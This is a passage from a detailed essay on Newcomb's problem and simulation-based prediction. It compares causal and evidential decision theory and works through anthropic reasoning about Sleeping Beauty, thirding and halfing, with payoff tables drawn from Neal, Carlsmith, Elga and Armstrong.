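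The other reason for doubt is that a capable agent might pick an experiment at random, and Omega might not have simulated the world well enough to give the right result. Kovarik and colleagues say that whether such a test could work depends on how much the agent can see. In their example, Alice and Bob each authorize Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs the programs in nested simulations and pays out the amounts that the outermost pair returns. Neither program can discover whether its answer will move real money unless Cecile's computer has a security flaw. If the programs instead had to log in to Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

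Newcomb's problem is closer to the first case than it may seem. You are in a closed room with two boxes, some paper and plenty of time. Neal notes that Omega must simulate both you and the room, and that nothing from outside may disturb the room. But Omega can wait to see which tests you try and calculate only those results. Multiplying two long numbers on paper would take it almost no computation, though simulating what you see in an hour with a good microscope would be harder.

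You might also suspect that no real boxes exist and that Omega has invented the whole scenario. Neal admits that this would be a major worry for anyone who knew that Omega could simulate them, but he sets it aside. Kovarik and colleagues explain that an agent in their setting can have a fairly complete picture of the world and be unsure only of its own place in it. The worry about an invented scenario is different, because if you learned that your entire world was a simulation, you would have to revise the picture itself.

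### What Omega tells the simulation

Omega tells you that it has already filled the box. If you are the simulation, this is false, because Omega is still waiting for your answer. According to the LessWrong post *Omega lies*, the supposedly trustworthy Omega therefore deceives the simulated you, and the usual arguments work only because the simulated you believes it.

The case for two-boxing assumes that the contents of the box are already fixed. You can't rely on that assumption if you might be the simulation, for which it is false. Neal accepts that this uncertainty may violate one of his own conditions for a Newcomb problem, that you know how the whole setup works. On a strict reading of that condition, he says, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. He argues for one-boxing only on a looser reading, which still counts this as a Newcomb problem.

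Some commenters on *Omega lies* denied that Omega lies. One thought that what Omega says in the simulation is about the simulated world and can be true there. The simulation could contain a box that is already full. Omega would then be honest, but that wouldn't help the two-boxer, because the contents of the real box would still depend on the simulation's answer.

Another commenter proposed that Omega should say, "Either I am simulating you to gauge your response, or this is reality", and add that if this is reality, it has already predicted your response. This statement is true whether you are in the simulation or in reality. Omega also tells you outright that you might be in the simulation, which Aaronson and Neal had to argue for.

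Suppose instead that Omega says, "You are the real one." What this tells you depends on who else hears it:

- If only the real you hears it, the simulation is in a different situation from yours. It may take one box in the hope of filling the real one, while you take both. Omega's prediction is then wrong.
- If the simulation hears it too, the words are false in one of the two places. They give you no information about where you are.
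- If Omega never says this falsely, even to a simulation, you can believe it. But then Omega can't have simulated anyone hearing those words, and must have predicted your response to them in some other way.

In the last case you no longer have that doubt, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when Omega uses statistics. Kovarik and colleagues find the same result in a simpler version of their device, which runs one simulation and shows it only to the real agents. Anyone who sees a simulation on the screen knows that they are real and that their choice can no longer influence the other agent. In the prisoners' dilemma, the real agents therefore betray each other, as they would without the device.

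### Simulations, proofs and other predictions

A commenter on *Omega lies* complained that a CDT agent who reasons this way needs a method for finding its copies in the world, and that nobody knows how to design one. Why does a simulation count as a copy when a prediction doesn't? What about an imprecise simulation, or one that Omega has encrypted?

The discussion turned to whether every perfect prediction is a simulation in disguise. One participant offered a program that does a great deal of irrelevant arithmetic and then returns 42. Here is a shorter one of the same sort:

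```
def predictable():
    n = 0
    for i in range(1000000):
        n = n + i
    return 42
```

The middle lines add up a million numbers, but the program never uses the total. You can see without adding anything that it will return 42. An opponent replied that only "return 42" affects the output, and that you did run that part in your head.

Both of them have a point. If Omega proves from your brain's structure that you will take one box, the proof must somehow reflect whatever your choice depends on. That may be hardly anything for someone who one-boxes by reflex, and almost everything for the person who counts letters. But a proof can skip steps, as you skipped the million additions. If you are thinking about Andrew now, and nothing in Omega's proof corresponds to your memory of him, then the proof doesn't include your point of view and you are not in it, even though it predicts your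 choice correctly.

This suggests an objection to the whole approach. The match may be what matters, and doubt about who you are may be a distraction. Suppose two identical programs are in separate rooms. Each can either send the other a million dollars or keep $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. You are one of them and don't know which. The uncertainty makes no difference to CDT, because in either room keeping the $1,000 leaves you $1,000 better off than sending the million. Both programs therefore keep the $1,000, although each would have received a million if both had sent it. Now suppose one program has a red hat and the other a blue one, and neither cares about hats. Each knows which one it is, and their choices still match.

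If you are sure that the programs should send the money, the reason can't be that they might be each other. You may then suspect that the real reason for one-boxing isn't that you might be the simulation. Someone who agrees with Lewis and would keep the $1,000 doesn't have this problem. Aaronson and Neal offered an explanation of how one-boxing could be rational in Newcomb's problem, and it can be right about that problem without covering every case in which two choices match.

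You could answer the objection by separating a person from the procedure that settles their decision. Your full set of memories and habits may exist in only one place, or in two if Omega has simulated you fully. The few steps that settle a simple choice can run in many more places, including the program with the other hat and an Omega that can't predict what you will order for lunch. If two shopkeepers multiply 7 by 8, they both get 56, though neither controls the other's answer. On this view, it is enough that the procedure you are following is also running in Omega's computer, whether or not you are there yourself. The drawback is that "you" in this sense no longer means the person who remembers summer camp.

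Cooper and colleagues keep the idea that you might be somewhere else, but apply it more widely. They suggest that even if Omega doesn't literally simulate you, you should perhaps still think you might be an entity in its mind, because whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If you believe that Omega's prediction is certain to match your action, you could treat the prediction as an exact copy of yourself. Their model therefore doesn't distinguish exact copies, which have the same observations as you, from decision-theoretic copies, which need only act as you do in all relevant situations.

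The suggestion is hard to accept as a claim about where you might be. In the earlier example of a program that looks people up in a list of correct choices, the entry beside your name is sure to match what you do, but it is two words long and doesn't deliberate. You are deliberating, so you are not the entry. The suggestion is more attractive as a way of calculating, because it lets a follower of CDT take account of every reliable match without asking how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues extend it to a predictor who is right only three times in four, whom they model as simulating you if a coin lands tails and otherwise filling the box at random. Neal's predictor with the church lists might be about that accurate, and he would deny that you could be anywhere in its records.

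We call something a *copy* of you if you can't tell its situation from yours and it decides as you do. The table compares this definition with Aaronson's test, which is whether something could predict all your behavior, and with the matching choices that Cooper and colleagues rely on. In every row except the one about zombies, we assume that functionalism is true.

| What Omega uses | Could you be it, for all you can tell? | Could it predict all your behavior? | Is it sure to choose as you do? |
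|---|---|---|---|
| A full and accurate simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A zombie that behaves exactly like you | No, if you know you are conscious | Yes | Yes |
| A proof about your choice of boxes only | No | No | Yes |
| Statistics that are right 80% of the time | No | No | No |

Even a copy in the full sense may not always choose as you do. Neal imagines an Omega who runs three simulations of you and predicts whatever the majority chooses. You and the simulations share a policy of taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times, but each of you makes a separate random draw. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, and the real you occasionally gets an extra $1,000. On average, this policy earns eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal takes this gain to refute the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must always make the same choice.

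## Work out what each choice causes and what the simulation cares about

Neal's gain of eight cents depended on three simulations that might disagree. The calculation is simpler if Omega runs one accurate simulation and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. Suppose Omega does this, the simulation is conscious, and you think you are equally likely to be the simulated person or the real one. Suppose also that, whichever you are, you want the real person to leave with as much money as possible. If you follow CDT, you then take one box. This result depends as much on the assumption about what you want as on the assumption that you might be the simulation.

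### What your act causes in each position

If you are the real person, Omega has already filled the boxes, and your choice only determines whether you collect the extra $1,000. If you are the simulated person, your choice determines whether Omega puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box, but not whether the real person later takes the $1,000 as well. Cooper and colleagues point out that you can influence either the physical choice or the prediction, but never both, because you are either the real person or the simulated one.

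Neal sets out the payoffs as follows. Every amount is what the real person receives.

| Your choice | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the real person will take one box | You are the simulation; the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
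| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In both columns where you are real, two-boxing is $1,000 better, as in the original problem. In the columns where you are the simulation, one-boxing is $1,000,000 better. Two-boxing is therefore no longer better in every case, so under CDT you have to weigh being real and being the simulation by how likely each is.

It doesn't have to know what the other person will do, because the advantage of one-boxing depends only on which position you are in. With a probability of 1/2 for each position, the advantage is:

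0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The expected values do depend on what you think the other person will do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, supposes you are 99% confident that both the real person and the simulated one will take one box. One-boxing then has an expected value of $995,005, and two-boxing $495,505. If you are instead 99% confident that both will take two boxes, one-boxing has an expected value of $505,495, and two-boxing $5,995. One-boxing is ahead by $499,500 in both cases, so a follower of CDT who expects to take two boxes has a reason to switch, and one who expects to take one box does not.

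The calculation assumes that Omega always fills the box according to the simulation's choice. If Neal's careless assistant instead fills it wrongly a quarter of the time, and you are the simulation, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. That increase is worth $500,000 instead of $1,000,000. The overall advantage of one-boxing falls to $249,500, so one-boxing is still clearly better.

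### Why EDT gives a figure about twice as large

Since you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulated one, Neal also averages the payoffs for the two cases. For example, if you take one box and the other person takes both, the real person gets nothing if you are real and $1,001,000 if you are simulated. The average is $500,500.

| Your choice | The other person takes one box | The other person takes both |
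|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| Both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by $499,500 in each column, so it is now the choice that wins whatever the other person does. EDT uses the same amounts but treats your choice as evidence about which column you are in. Let R again be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and suppose that the real and simulated choices are equally good evidence for each other. The expected values are:

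- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500
- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

The terms with 1 − R cancel, so one-boxing is better by $999,000 × R. If Omega is almost always right, the advantage is nearly $999,000, or about twice the CDT figure.

Neal explains that CDT counts only what your own act causes, whereas EDT also counts the good news that the other person has probably done the same. Taking one box is worth $499,500 on average for each of the two people facing the choice, so the total benefit if both do it is $999,000. You can check this by setting R to 0.5, which makes your choice no evidence about the other person's. The EDT advantage is then $499,500, the same as in CDT.

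EDT's threshold of 0.5005 no longer applies, because $999,000 × R is positive whenever R is above zero. Even when your choice gives you no evidence about the other person, it may still fill the box.

Since both theories now recommend one box, this version of Newcomb's problem can't help us choose between them. Neal thinks this removes a major source of support for EDT. Many people find one-boxing obviously right when Omega is almost never wrong, and they count this against CDT. If only a simulation could be that accurate, CDT gives the answer they want. Supporters of EDT who think Omega could be as accurate another way will not accept Neal's conclusion.

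### How small the probability can be

The probability of being the simulation doesn't have to be anywhere near 1/2. Call it p. CDT recommends one-boxing when:

p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

This simplifies to p > 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. To take both boxes, you would have to be more than 99.9% sure you were the real person. The threshold depends on the prizes, just as Lewis's threshold for R did. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, p would have to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

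With the usual prizes, even people who doubt that a simulation could be conscious may have to take one box. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that a simulation of you would be conscious, and you split that 1% evenly between being the simulation and being the real person. Your p is then 0.5%, about five times the threshold, and one-boxing is better by 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $4,005. A two-boxer who relies on Searle's argument against functionalism therefore needs to be almost certain of it.

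### Whether this is still CDT

In 2024, a mathematics student who didn't know of Aaronson's or Neal's version published the same argument on LessWrong, in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. The student's agent has a 50% credence that it is the simulation and thinks the other person is equally likely to choose either way. One-boxing is then worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, so the gap is again $499,500.

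The student also applies the idea to *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You learn that the coin landed tails, so paying seems to cost you $100 and gain you nothing. But suppose Omega predicts by simulating you, and runs the simulation only after heads. The simulated person also hears that the coin landed tails, and if you are that person, agreeing to pay earns your real counterpart $1,000,000. With equal chances of being either, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Equal chances are easier to defend here than in Newcomb's problem, because only one person hears the request whichever way the coin lands.

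One commenter objected that a theory that recommends one-boxing on these grounds is no longer CDT. Omega acts before the agent decides, so the commenter thought an agent who hopes to influence Omega must believe in backward causation. The student replied by distinguishing the real person, A, from the simulated person, B. Only B's choice influences the prediction, and B chooses before Omega makes it. This looks like backward causation only because neither A nor B knows which of them they are.

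The commenter, still unconvinced, suggested that CDT can't accommodate a simulation so good that the prediction is binding, since the real choice is then entangled with an earlier event. Neal, who had joined the discussion under the student's post, answered that you can treat A and B as two people making two decisions, which will probably match if the simulation is good, rather than as entangled choices. Neal added that people are often unsure of their place in the world in less drastic ways. For example, you might know from family stories that you are descended from somebody famous, but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild.

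He also pointed out that we often act without knowing whether somebody else has already decided. Suppose you write to a committee in support of a friend's job application, and you don't know if the committee has voted yet. If it has, your letter can't change the vote. You post it anyway, because the chance that it will arrive in time is worth more than the price of the stamp. Nobody thinks this involves backward causation or is a problem for CDT, and the calculation for the boxes has the same form.

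Carlsmith, who takes one box, raises a different objection, that doubts about being a simulation aren't what makes one-boxing persuasive. Carlsmith imagines playing many rounds with toy money, trying every trick to fool Omega, and finding each time that one-boxing is followed by a million and two-boxing by a thousand. After enough rounds, you would feel that you knew what each choice led to and would hardly wonder how Omega did it. This describes the intuition fairly, but Carlsmith also admits that it is strongest when Omega can follow arbitrary tricks such as Aaronson's letter-counting, and those are the cases in which Aaronson and Neal think Omega must be running a simulation. Doubt about whether you are a simulation could therefore justify one-boxing even if it isn't why people choose it.

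### If the simulation cares only about itself

The comparison with the letter is imperfect because a simulated person may not want what the real person wants, whereas you want your friend to get the job whether or not the committee has met. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here, since it requires an agent who knew it was the simulation to still try to do its best for its real counterpart. The student says that if you were designing an agent, you would at least want to build in this motive. But that doesn't give a simulated person who already exists and has other motives a reason to help the real one.

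Carlsmith describes such a person. Omega will shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so the simulated person gets nothing from either choice and doesn't care about the boxes: "the world is dust and ashes". The real person is an ordinary follower of CDT and wants both boxes. When you don't know which one you are, taking both boxes loses you nothing if you are the simulation and gains you $1,000 if you are real. In Carlsmith's example, you start out 99% confident that both versions of you will two-box, so one-boxing is worth $5,000 and two-boxing is worth $5,500.

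For this kind of agent, two-boxing is better by (1 − p) × $1,000. That advantage is positive unless you are certain to be the simulation, so raising p to 90% or 99% shrinks it but doesn't remove it. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because your choice is still evidence of what the simulation did, and the real person benefits if the box is full.

Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the simulated person has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that they aren't the real one. Neal also doubts that the attitude is coherent, since it requires caring about "me" separately from caring about people who resemble me, even very closely. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone with this attitude should also be indifferent to their own future self. A decision affects only the future, so such an egoist would have no reason to decide anything.

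Some might think a simulated person ought to care about the real one, but Carlsmith replies that purely indexical selfishness is consistent and easy to understand. A preference is *indexical* if it refers to the person who has it, as "I want to be comfortable" does. Anyone who says the simulation should care about its counterpart is objecting to what an agent wants, whereas decision theorists usually take an agent's aims as given and ask which act serves them best. The argument would then show only that CDT recommends one-boxing to people with a certain kind of concern for their copies, and Carlsmith asks, "But what about everyone else?"

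Neal's argument seems to show that such selfishness is strange, not that it is incoherent. An egoist can say they care about whoever will continue their present experience and remember it. Their self tomorrow fits that description, but the real person doesn't, because the real person comes from the body Omega scanned, and nothing the simulated person is feeling now will be passed on to them. The real person will have very similar memories of the room, but those will be memories of their own time in it. Whether this difference is worth caring about is an old dispute about personal identity that a decision theory can't settle.

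In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, you care only about the money you get. That doesn't settle what the simulation cares about either, because two people might be "you". One of Neal's conditions is that participants have no wish to affect what any other participant receives. If A and B are two people, as Neal said on LessWrong, a strict reading of this condition means that B has no wish to help A. Neal presumably meant other people who play the game on other occasions. Still, the sympathy his argument needs is his own addition to the standard problem.

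He doesn't need to add much. Suppose a simulated person values each dollar the real person gets at some fraction, s, of its worth to the real person. If you are equally likely to be either, CDT recommends one-boxing when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so s only has to exceed one thousandth. The simulated person loses nothing by taking one box, and most people would do a stranger a large favor if they lost nothing by it. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies only to people who are almost completely indifferent to their counterparts, although for them it is decisive.

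Many aims don't require the copies to care about each other. If you want the million because you have promised it to a hospital, you want the hospital to get it whether you are the real agent or the simulation. The same is true of an AI system whose only goal is to increase some quantity in the outside world. The difficulty arises for people who want the money for their own enjoyment.

The issue arises most sharply in the case of two identical programs in separate rooms. Carlsmith describes the programs as indexically selfish, and he regards the case as stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem. A commenter on his essay agreed that doubts about who you are don't help CDT with selfish agents, but wasn't sure that EDT alone solves the problem either.

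### Playing for time

Besides the two options considered so far, the simulated person could keep deliberating and not answer. They have an obvious reason to do this if they care about their own future and suspect that it will end when they answer. The rules allow it, since participants have ample time to deliberate.

An agent who doesn't know whether they are the simulated person or the real one has to weigh the extra life they might gain by stalling against the afternoon they might waste. If another hour of life matters much more to the simulated person than an hour of waiting does to the real one, a selfish agent will stall. A sympathetic agent might stall too, since they can want their counterpart to have the million and still want to live for another hour.

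Omega can wait a while for an answer, because in Neal's version the simulation runs faster than real life. Neal mentions that Omega could also slow down time for the real person with a strong gravitational field, though he calls such methods "utterly impractical". But Omega can't wait forever, because it has to fill the box before the real person starts to deliberate. If you would never answer, Omega never gets its prediction, and the real person never reaches the boxes. So if you find yourself in the room, you must be the simulation.

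The simplest remedy is a deadline, such as the one Neal uses in a variant where the participant can repeatedly change their mind. After ten hours, whatever choice is on the display becomes final. A simulated person could use all ten hours but would gain nothing by refusing to choose at the end. The deadline doesn't change the calculation for the boxes, so under CDT an agent who cares about the real person still takes one box and a purely selfish agent still takes two.

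Omega could also change what the choice is worth to a selfish simulation. Suppose it lets a simulated person who takes one box live on for a pleasant afternoon, shuts down one who takes both, and tells everyone in advance. If the afternoon is worth more than $1,000 to you, and you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulated one, CDT recommends one-boxing even if you care only about yourself.

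### The box's contents as an effect of your act

Your act directly causes the contents of the opaque box if you are the simulation, but not if you are standing in front of the real boxes. In the simulation's case, the contents are an ordinary effect of your act, neither an output nor a side effect. You don't know which case you are in, so CDT values this effect at p × $1,000,000, where p is the probability that you are the simulation.

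This makes precise the remark under *Functional Side Effects* that whether simulating someone is an output depends on your anthropic assumptions. Those assumptions set the value of p, which determines how much weight you should give to the possibility that your present act decides what goes into the box. They don't change what happens in either run of your decision function.

A simulated person's choice has the same effect on the box whether they are selfish or sympathetic, but a selfish one doesn't care about that effect. When both versions of you are sympathetic and take one box, the real person gives up $1,000 for the sake of filling the box, which their own choice doesn't do. They find the million because the simulated person, who had the same doubt about which version they were, made the same choice, and that choice filled the box.

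## Assign a probability to being the simulation

If you are certain that Omega runs one conscious simulation of you, both of the main rules for self-locating belief give a probability p of 1/2 that you are the simulation. The rules give different values of p when you don't know how many simulations there are, for example because Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to run one. With the usual prizes, this difference almost never changes which boxes you should take, but with smaller prizes it can.

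### One simulation for certain

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battle station on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be just as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and so should surrender.

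This relies on the principle that two positions deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from within. Elga defends it with the case of Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him overnight and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Suppose he wakes up 90% confident that he is the original, then learns that either he is the original and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. His confidence in heads should then rise from 10% to 50%, because he had considered these two possibilities equally likely (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9).

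Elga thinks Al's confidence in heads should stay at 10%. To show this, he changes the experiment so that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up knows what Al was told in the first version but has no new evidence about the coin, so heads is still 10% likely. Al's confidence can stay at 10% in the first version only if he began by thinking he was equally likely to be either person. Remembering Al's childhood doesn't show that he is Al, because the duplicate has the same memories. If he trusted those memories in the second version, he would be confident that the coin had landed heads, which had only a 10% chance.

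The simulated person and the real one belong to the same world and can't tell which of the two they are, so the probability of being either one is 1/2. With three simulations, Neal puts the probability of being simulated at 3/4, and with n simulations it is n/(n + 1).

Elga's principle doesn't determine how likely it is that Omega ran a simulation, because that depends on which world is actual. He rejects as absurd a principle that would give equal probability to indistinguishable positions in *different* worlds, since it would require you to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body.

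### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example of an uncertain number of copies comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you briefly on Monday, give you a drug that makes you forget Monday, and wake you again on Tuesday. When you wake up, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

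Elga answers 1/3. You could be in any of three positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no reason to favor either day, so the two tails positions are equally likely. The researchers could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, since they wake you on Monday whatever the result. If you learned that it was Monday, you would be predicting a fair toss that hadn't happened yet, so the two Monday positions are equally likely. All three positions therefore have probability 1/3.

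David Lewis replied in 2001 that the probability of heads is 1/2. On Sunday you knew that the coin was fair and that you would wake up at least once, so you learn nothing relevant by waking up. But he gives Monday after heads a probability of 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4, so if you then learn that it is Monday, your confidence in heads rises to 2/3. Neal finds this ridiculous, because you would be in the same position as anyone predicting a fair coin toss after a good night's sleep.

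Both answers generalize to rules for any number of worlds:

- *Thirding*, also called the self-indication assumption, makes the probability of a position proportional to the expected number of copies in it. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes this as reasoning as if you were a random choice from all the observers you might be.
- *Halfing*, which follows from the self-sampling assumption, keeps the prior probability of each world and divides it equally among the copies there.

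Thirding in effect multiplies the probability of each world by the number of copies in it. If every world contains two copies, this doubles all the weights and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so thirders and halfers agree when the predictor is certain to run exactly one simulation.

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published work on the Sleeping Beauty problem defends thirding, and offers a new argument against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming she has no evidence about the coin, so her probability for heads is 1/2, and part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Waking up rules out this possibility, so her probability for heads must fall below 1/2. If she also considers the two days equally likely while dreaming, it falls to exactly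 1/3. Lewis's supporters can answer that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but it would be odd if that made such a difference. Another reply is open to double halfers, who keep the probability of heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday, and reject the ordinary rule for updating on such news.

Thirding also has an awkward consequence, because it favors worlds that contain many copies of you. Suppose you hear a rumor that Omega runs a trillion simulations instead of one, and you would normally give it one chance in a million. A thirder weights each possibility by the number of copies of you it contains, about a trillion against two, and so accepts the rumor at odds of about 500,000 to 1. Philosophers call the cosmic version of this objection the presumptuous philosopher, after a character who is sure that the universe contains vast numbers of observers and dismisses physicists'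 evidence against it.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal also arrives at 1/3, but by a different method, which he calls *full non-indexical conditioning*. You take everything you remember and perceive, however trivial, and ask how likely each hypothesis makes it that *somebody* has exactly those memories and perceptions. You ignore the fact that this person is you. When Beauty wakes, she may see a fly crawling up the wall, and her heart will be beating at some particular rate. Any one waking is very unlikely to have exactly these details. They could occur in either of two wakings after tails but in only one after heads, so her evidence is about twice as likely after tails.

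He supports this with a case that has no memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't read. You are his child, and you haven't read it either. Your mother had a one in two chance of having his child if the coin landed heads, and was certain to if it landed tails, so you and she should both assign probability 1/3 to your being his only child. If you later find that your city comes first, the probability of heads returns to 1/2, as it does when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

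Neal also objects that the answer self-sampling gives depends on whom you count. A prince who sleeps in Beauty's room and wakes on both days, however the coin lands, should give heads a probability of 1/3 when he finds Beauty awake. Beauty has the same information, so it is hard to see why she should disagree. But self-sampling gives her 1/2 if she counts only her own wakings, 2/5 if she also counts the prince's, and almost exactly 1/3 if she counts those of everybody everywhere. Halfers therefore need a reason to count only copies of themselves, and that choice has no obvious connection to the coin.

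Neal's method relies on small differences between wakings. He thinks it is arguably impossible for Beauty to have exactly the same experience twice, and he expects any simulation of a human to be slightly inaccurate. But if you are a computer program, Omega can run you again on the same input and produce exactly the same experience. The extra run provides no second chance for your experience to occur, because it either occurs in both runs or in neither. By Neal's method, an exact simulation would therefore give you no evidence that Omega had run it. If a fair coin decided whether to run it, your probability that it ran would stay at 1/2, which is the halfers' answer.

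### A predictor who is right three times in four

The choice of rule matters for the imperfect predictor that Cooper and colleagues model with a fair coin. After heads, Omega fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. After tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Omega is right half the time after heads and always right after tails, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

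This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one copy of you after heads and two after tails:

| Your position | Thirding | Halfing | Effect of your taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | +$1,000,000 |

The last column gives the effect on the real person's winnings, assuming the simulated person cares about them. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by about $332,667 for a thirder and by $249,250 for a halfer.

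If Omega runs the simulation with probability q and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is (1 + q)/2. A thirder assigns a probability of q/(1 + q) to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns q/2. Both figures are 1/2 when q is 1. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1001, which requires q to be above 0.001 for a thirder and above about 0.002 for a halfer. The corresponding accuracy thresholds are 50.05% and about 50.1%, so the two rules lead to different choices only if Omega's accuracy is between them. The thirder's threshold of 50.05% is also the one we found for EDT when we ignored simulations.

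### Prizes for which the rule matters

To make the rules disagree about a better predictor, we have to bring the prizes closer together. In this example, the opaque box holds M when full, the transparent box holds K, and Omega is still right 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues don't calculate the thresholds for this case, but we can derive them from the table above.

Under CDT, your choice is worth M if you are the simulation and costs K if you are real:

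- With halfing, one-boxing is better if M/4 is more than 3K/4, so M must be more than 3K.
- With thirding, it is better if M/3 is more than 2K/3, so M must be more than 2K.

Under EDT, your choice is also evidence about what the other copy does. Assume that the two copies always choose alike. After heads, one-boxing still loses K. After tails, the real person gets M if you both take one box and K if you both take two, so one-boxing gains M − K whichever of them you are:

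- With halfing, heads and tails have equal weight, so one-boxing is better if (M − K)/2 is more than K/2. M must again be more than 2K.
- With thirding, tails has twice the weight, so one-boxing is better if 2(M − K)/3 is more than K/3, and M only has to be more than 1.5K.

Before Omega tosses the coin, the expected payoff is 3M/4 for always one-boxing and M/4 + K for always two-boxing. Always one-boxing is better if M is more than 2K.

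For example, let M be $2,500 and K be $1,000, so that the ratio is 2.5:

| How you decide | M/K must exceed | Advantage of one box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 3 | $625 − $750 = −$125 | Both boxes |
| CDT with thirding | 2 | $833 − $667 = $167 (rounded) | One box |
| EDT with halfing | 2 | $750 − $500 = $250 | One box |
| EDT with thirding | 1.5 | $1,000 − $333 = $667 | One box |
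| Best policy in advance | 2 | $1,875 − $1,625 = $250 | One box |

A halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes and wins $1,625 on average, while the others win $1,875. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake when the ratio is between 1.5 and 2. If M is $1,750, this agent takes one box and wins $1,312.50 on average, although taking both would win $1,437.50.

Armstrong observes that someone who combines EDT with self-sampling (halfing) generally makes the same decisions as someone who combines CDT with self-indication (thirding), and here both have a threshold of 2. Both combinations count the second copy once. EDT with halfing credits each copy with the joint result but adds no weight for the extra copy, while CDT with thirding adds that weight but credits each copy only with what its own act causes. EDT with thirding counts the second copy twice, because it credits the joint result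 and also adds the weight, and CDT with halfing doesn't count it.

You therefore can't infer what probability someone assigns to being the simulation from the boxes they take. The same difficulty arises with bets on the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and Armstrong takes this as a reason to stop asking for the probability.

### Deciding without a probability

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes up, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks how much she should pay for it. He assumes only that each result has a 1/2 chance, which nobody disputes, and that identical copies will make the same decision. The price she should pay then depends on what she wants.

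If she wants the money for a cause, and both copies support that cause, every profit or loss occurs twice after tails. At a price of x pounds, she expects the cause to gain

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so on Sunday she would want her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3. She pays the same price if she cares about the total welfare of all her copies. If she cares about their *average* welfare, the second purchase doesn't add anything, the expected gain is 1/2 − x, and she pays no more than £1/2. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although neither has used a probability for being in any particular position.

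Selfish Beauties are harder, because it isn't clear what a selfish person should count as herself. Armstrong finds that someone who identifies with her body will pay up to £2/3, while someone who identifies with whoever has her psychology will pay only £1/2, because after heads she cares about whichever copy exists.

We can apply this to the predictor who is right three times in four. If both copies want the real person to have the money, the profit after tails isn't doubled, since Omega pays out only once. One-boxing is then worth (M − K)/2 − K/2, so the threshold for M/K is 2, as it was for the best policy in advance. To get the halfer's threshold of 3, you would have to average the winnings over all the copies that exist, including a simulated person who never receives any money. The advantage of one-boxing would then be (M − 3K)/4, as in CDT with halfing. Hardly anybody values money like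 that, so a sympathetic agent has a reason not to choose like a halfer who follows CDT.

A follower of CDT may object that Armstrong treats the copies' decisions as linked even though neither causes the other. He accepts that one of his principles seems to assume EDT implicitly, but he needs that principle only for selfish agents. For agents with a shared aim, he relies on a weaker premise, that you can commit in advance to a choice you will still want to have made. Even so, Beauty can use his method only to decide what to pay for the coupon. If she is just curious whether the coin landed heads, the method gives her no answer, and Armstrong thinks this question has no single correct one.

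### Transparent boxes

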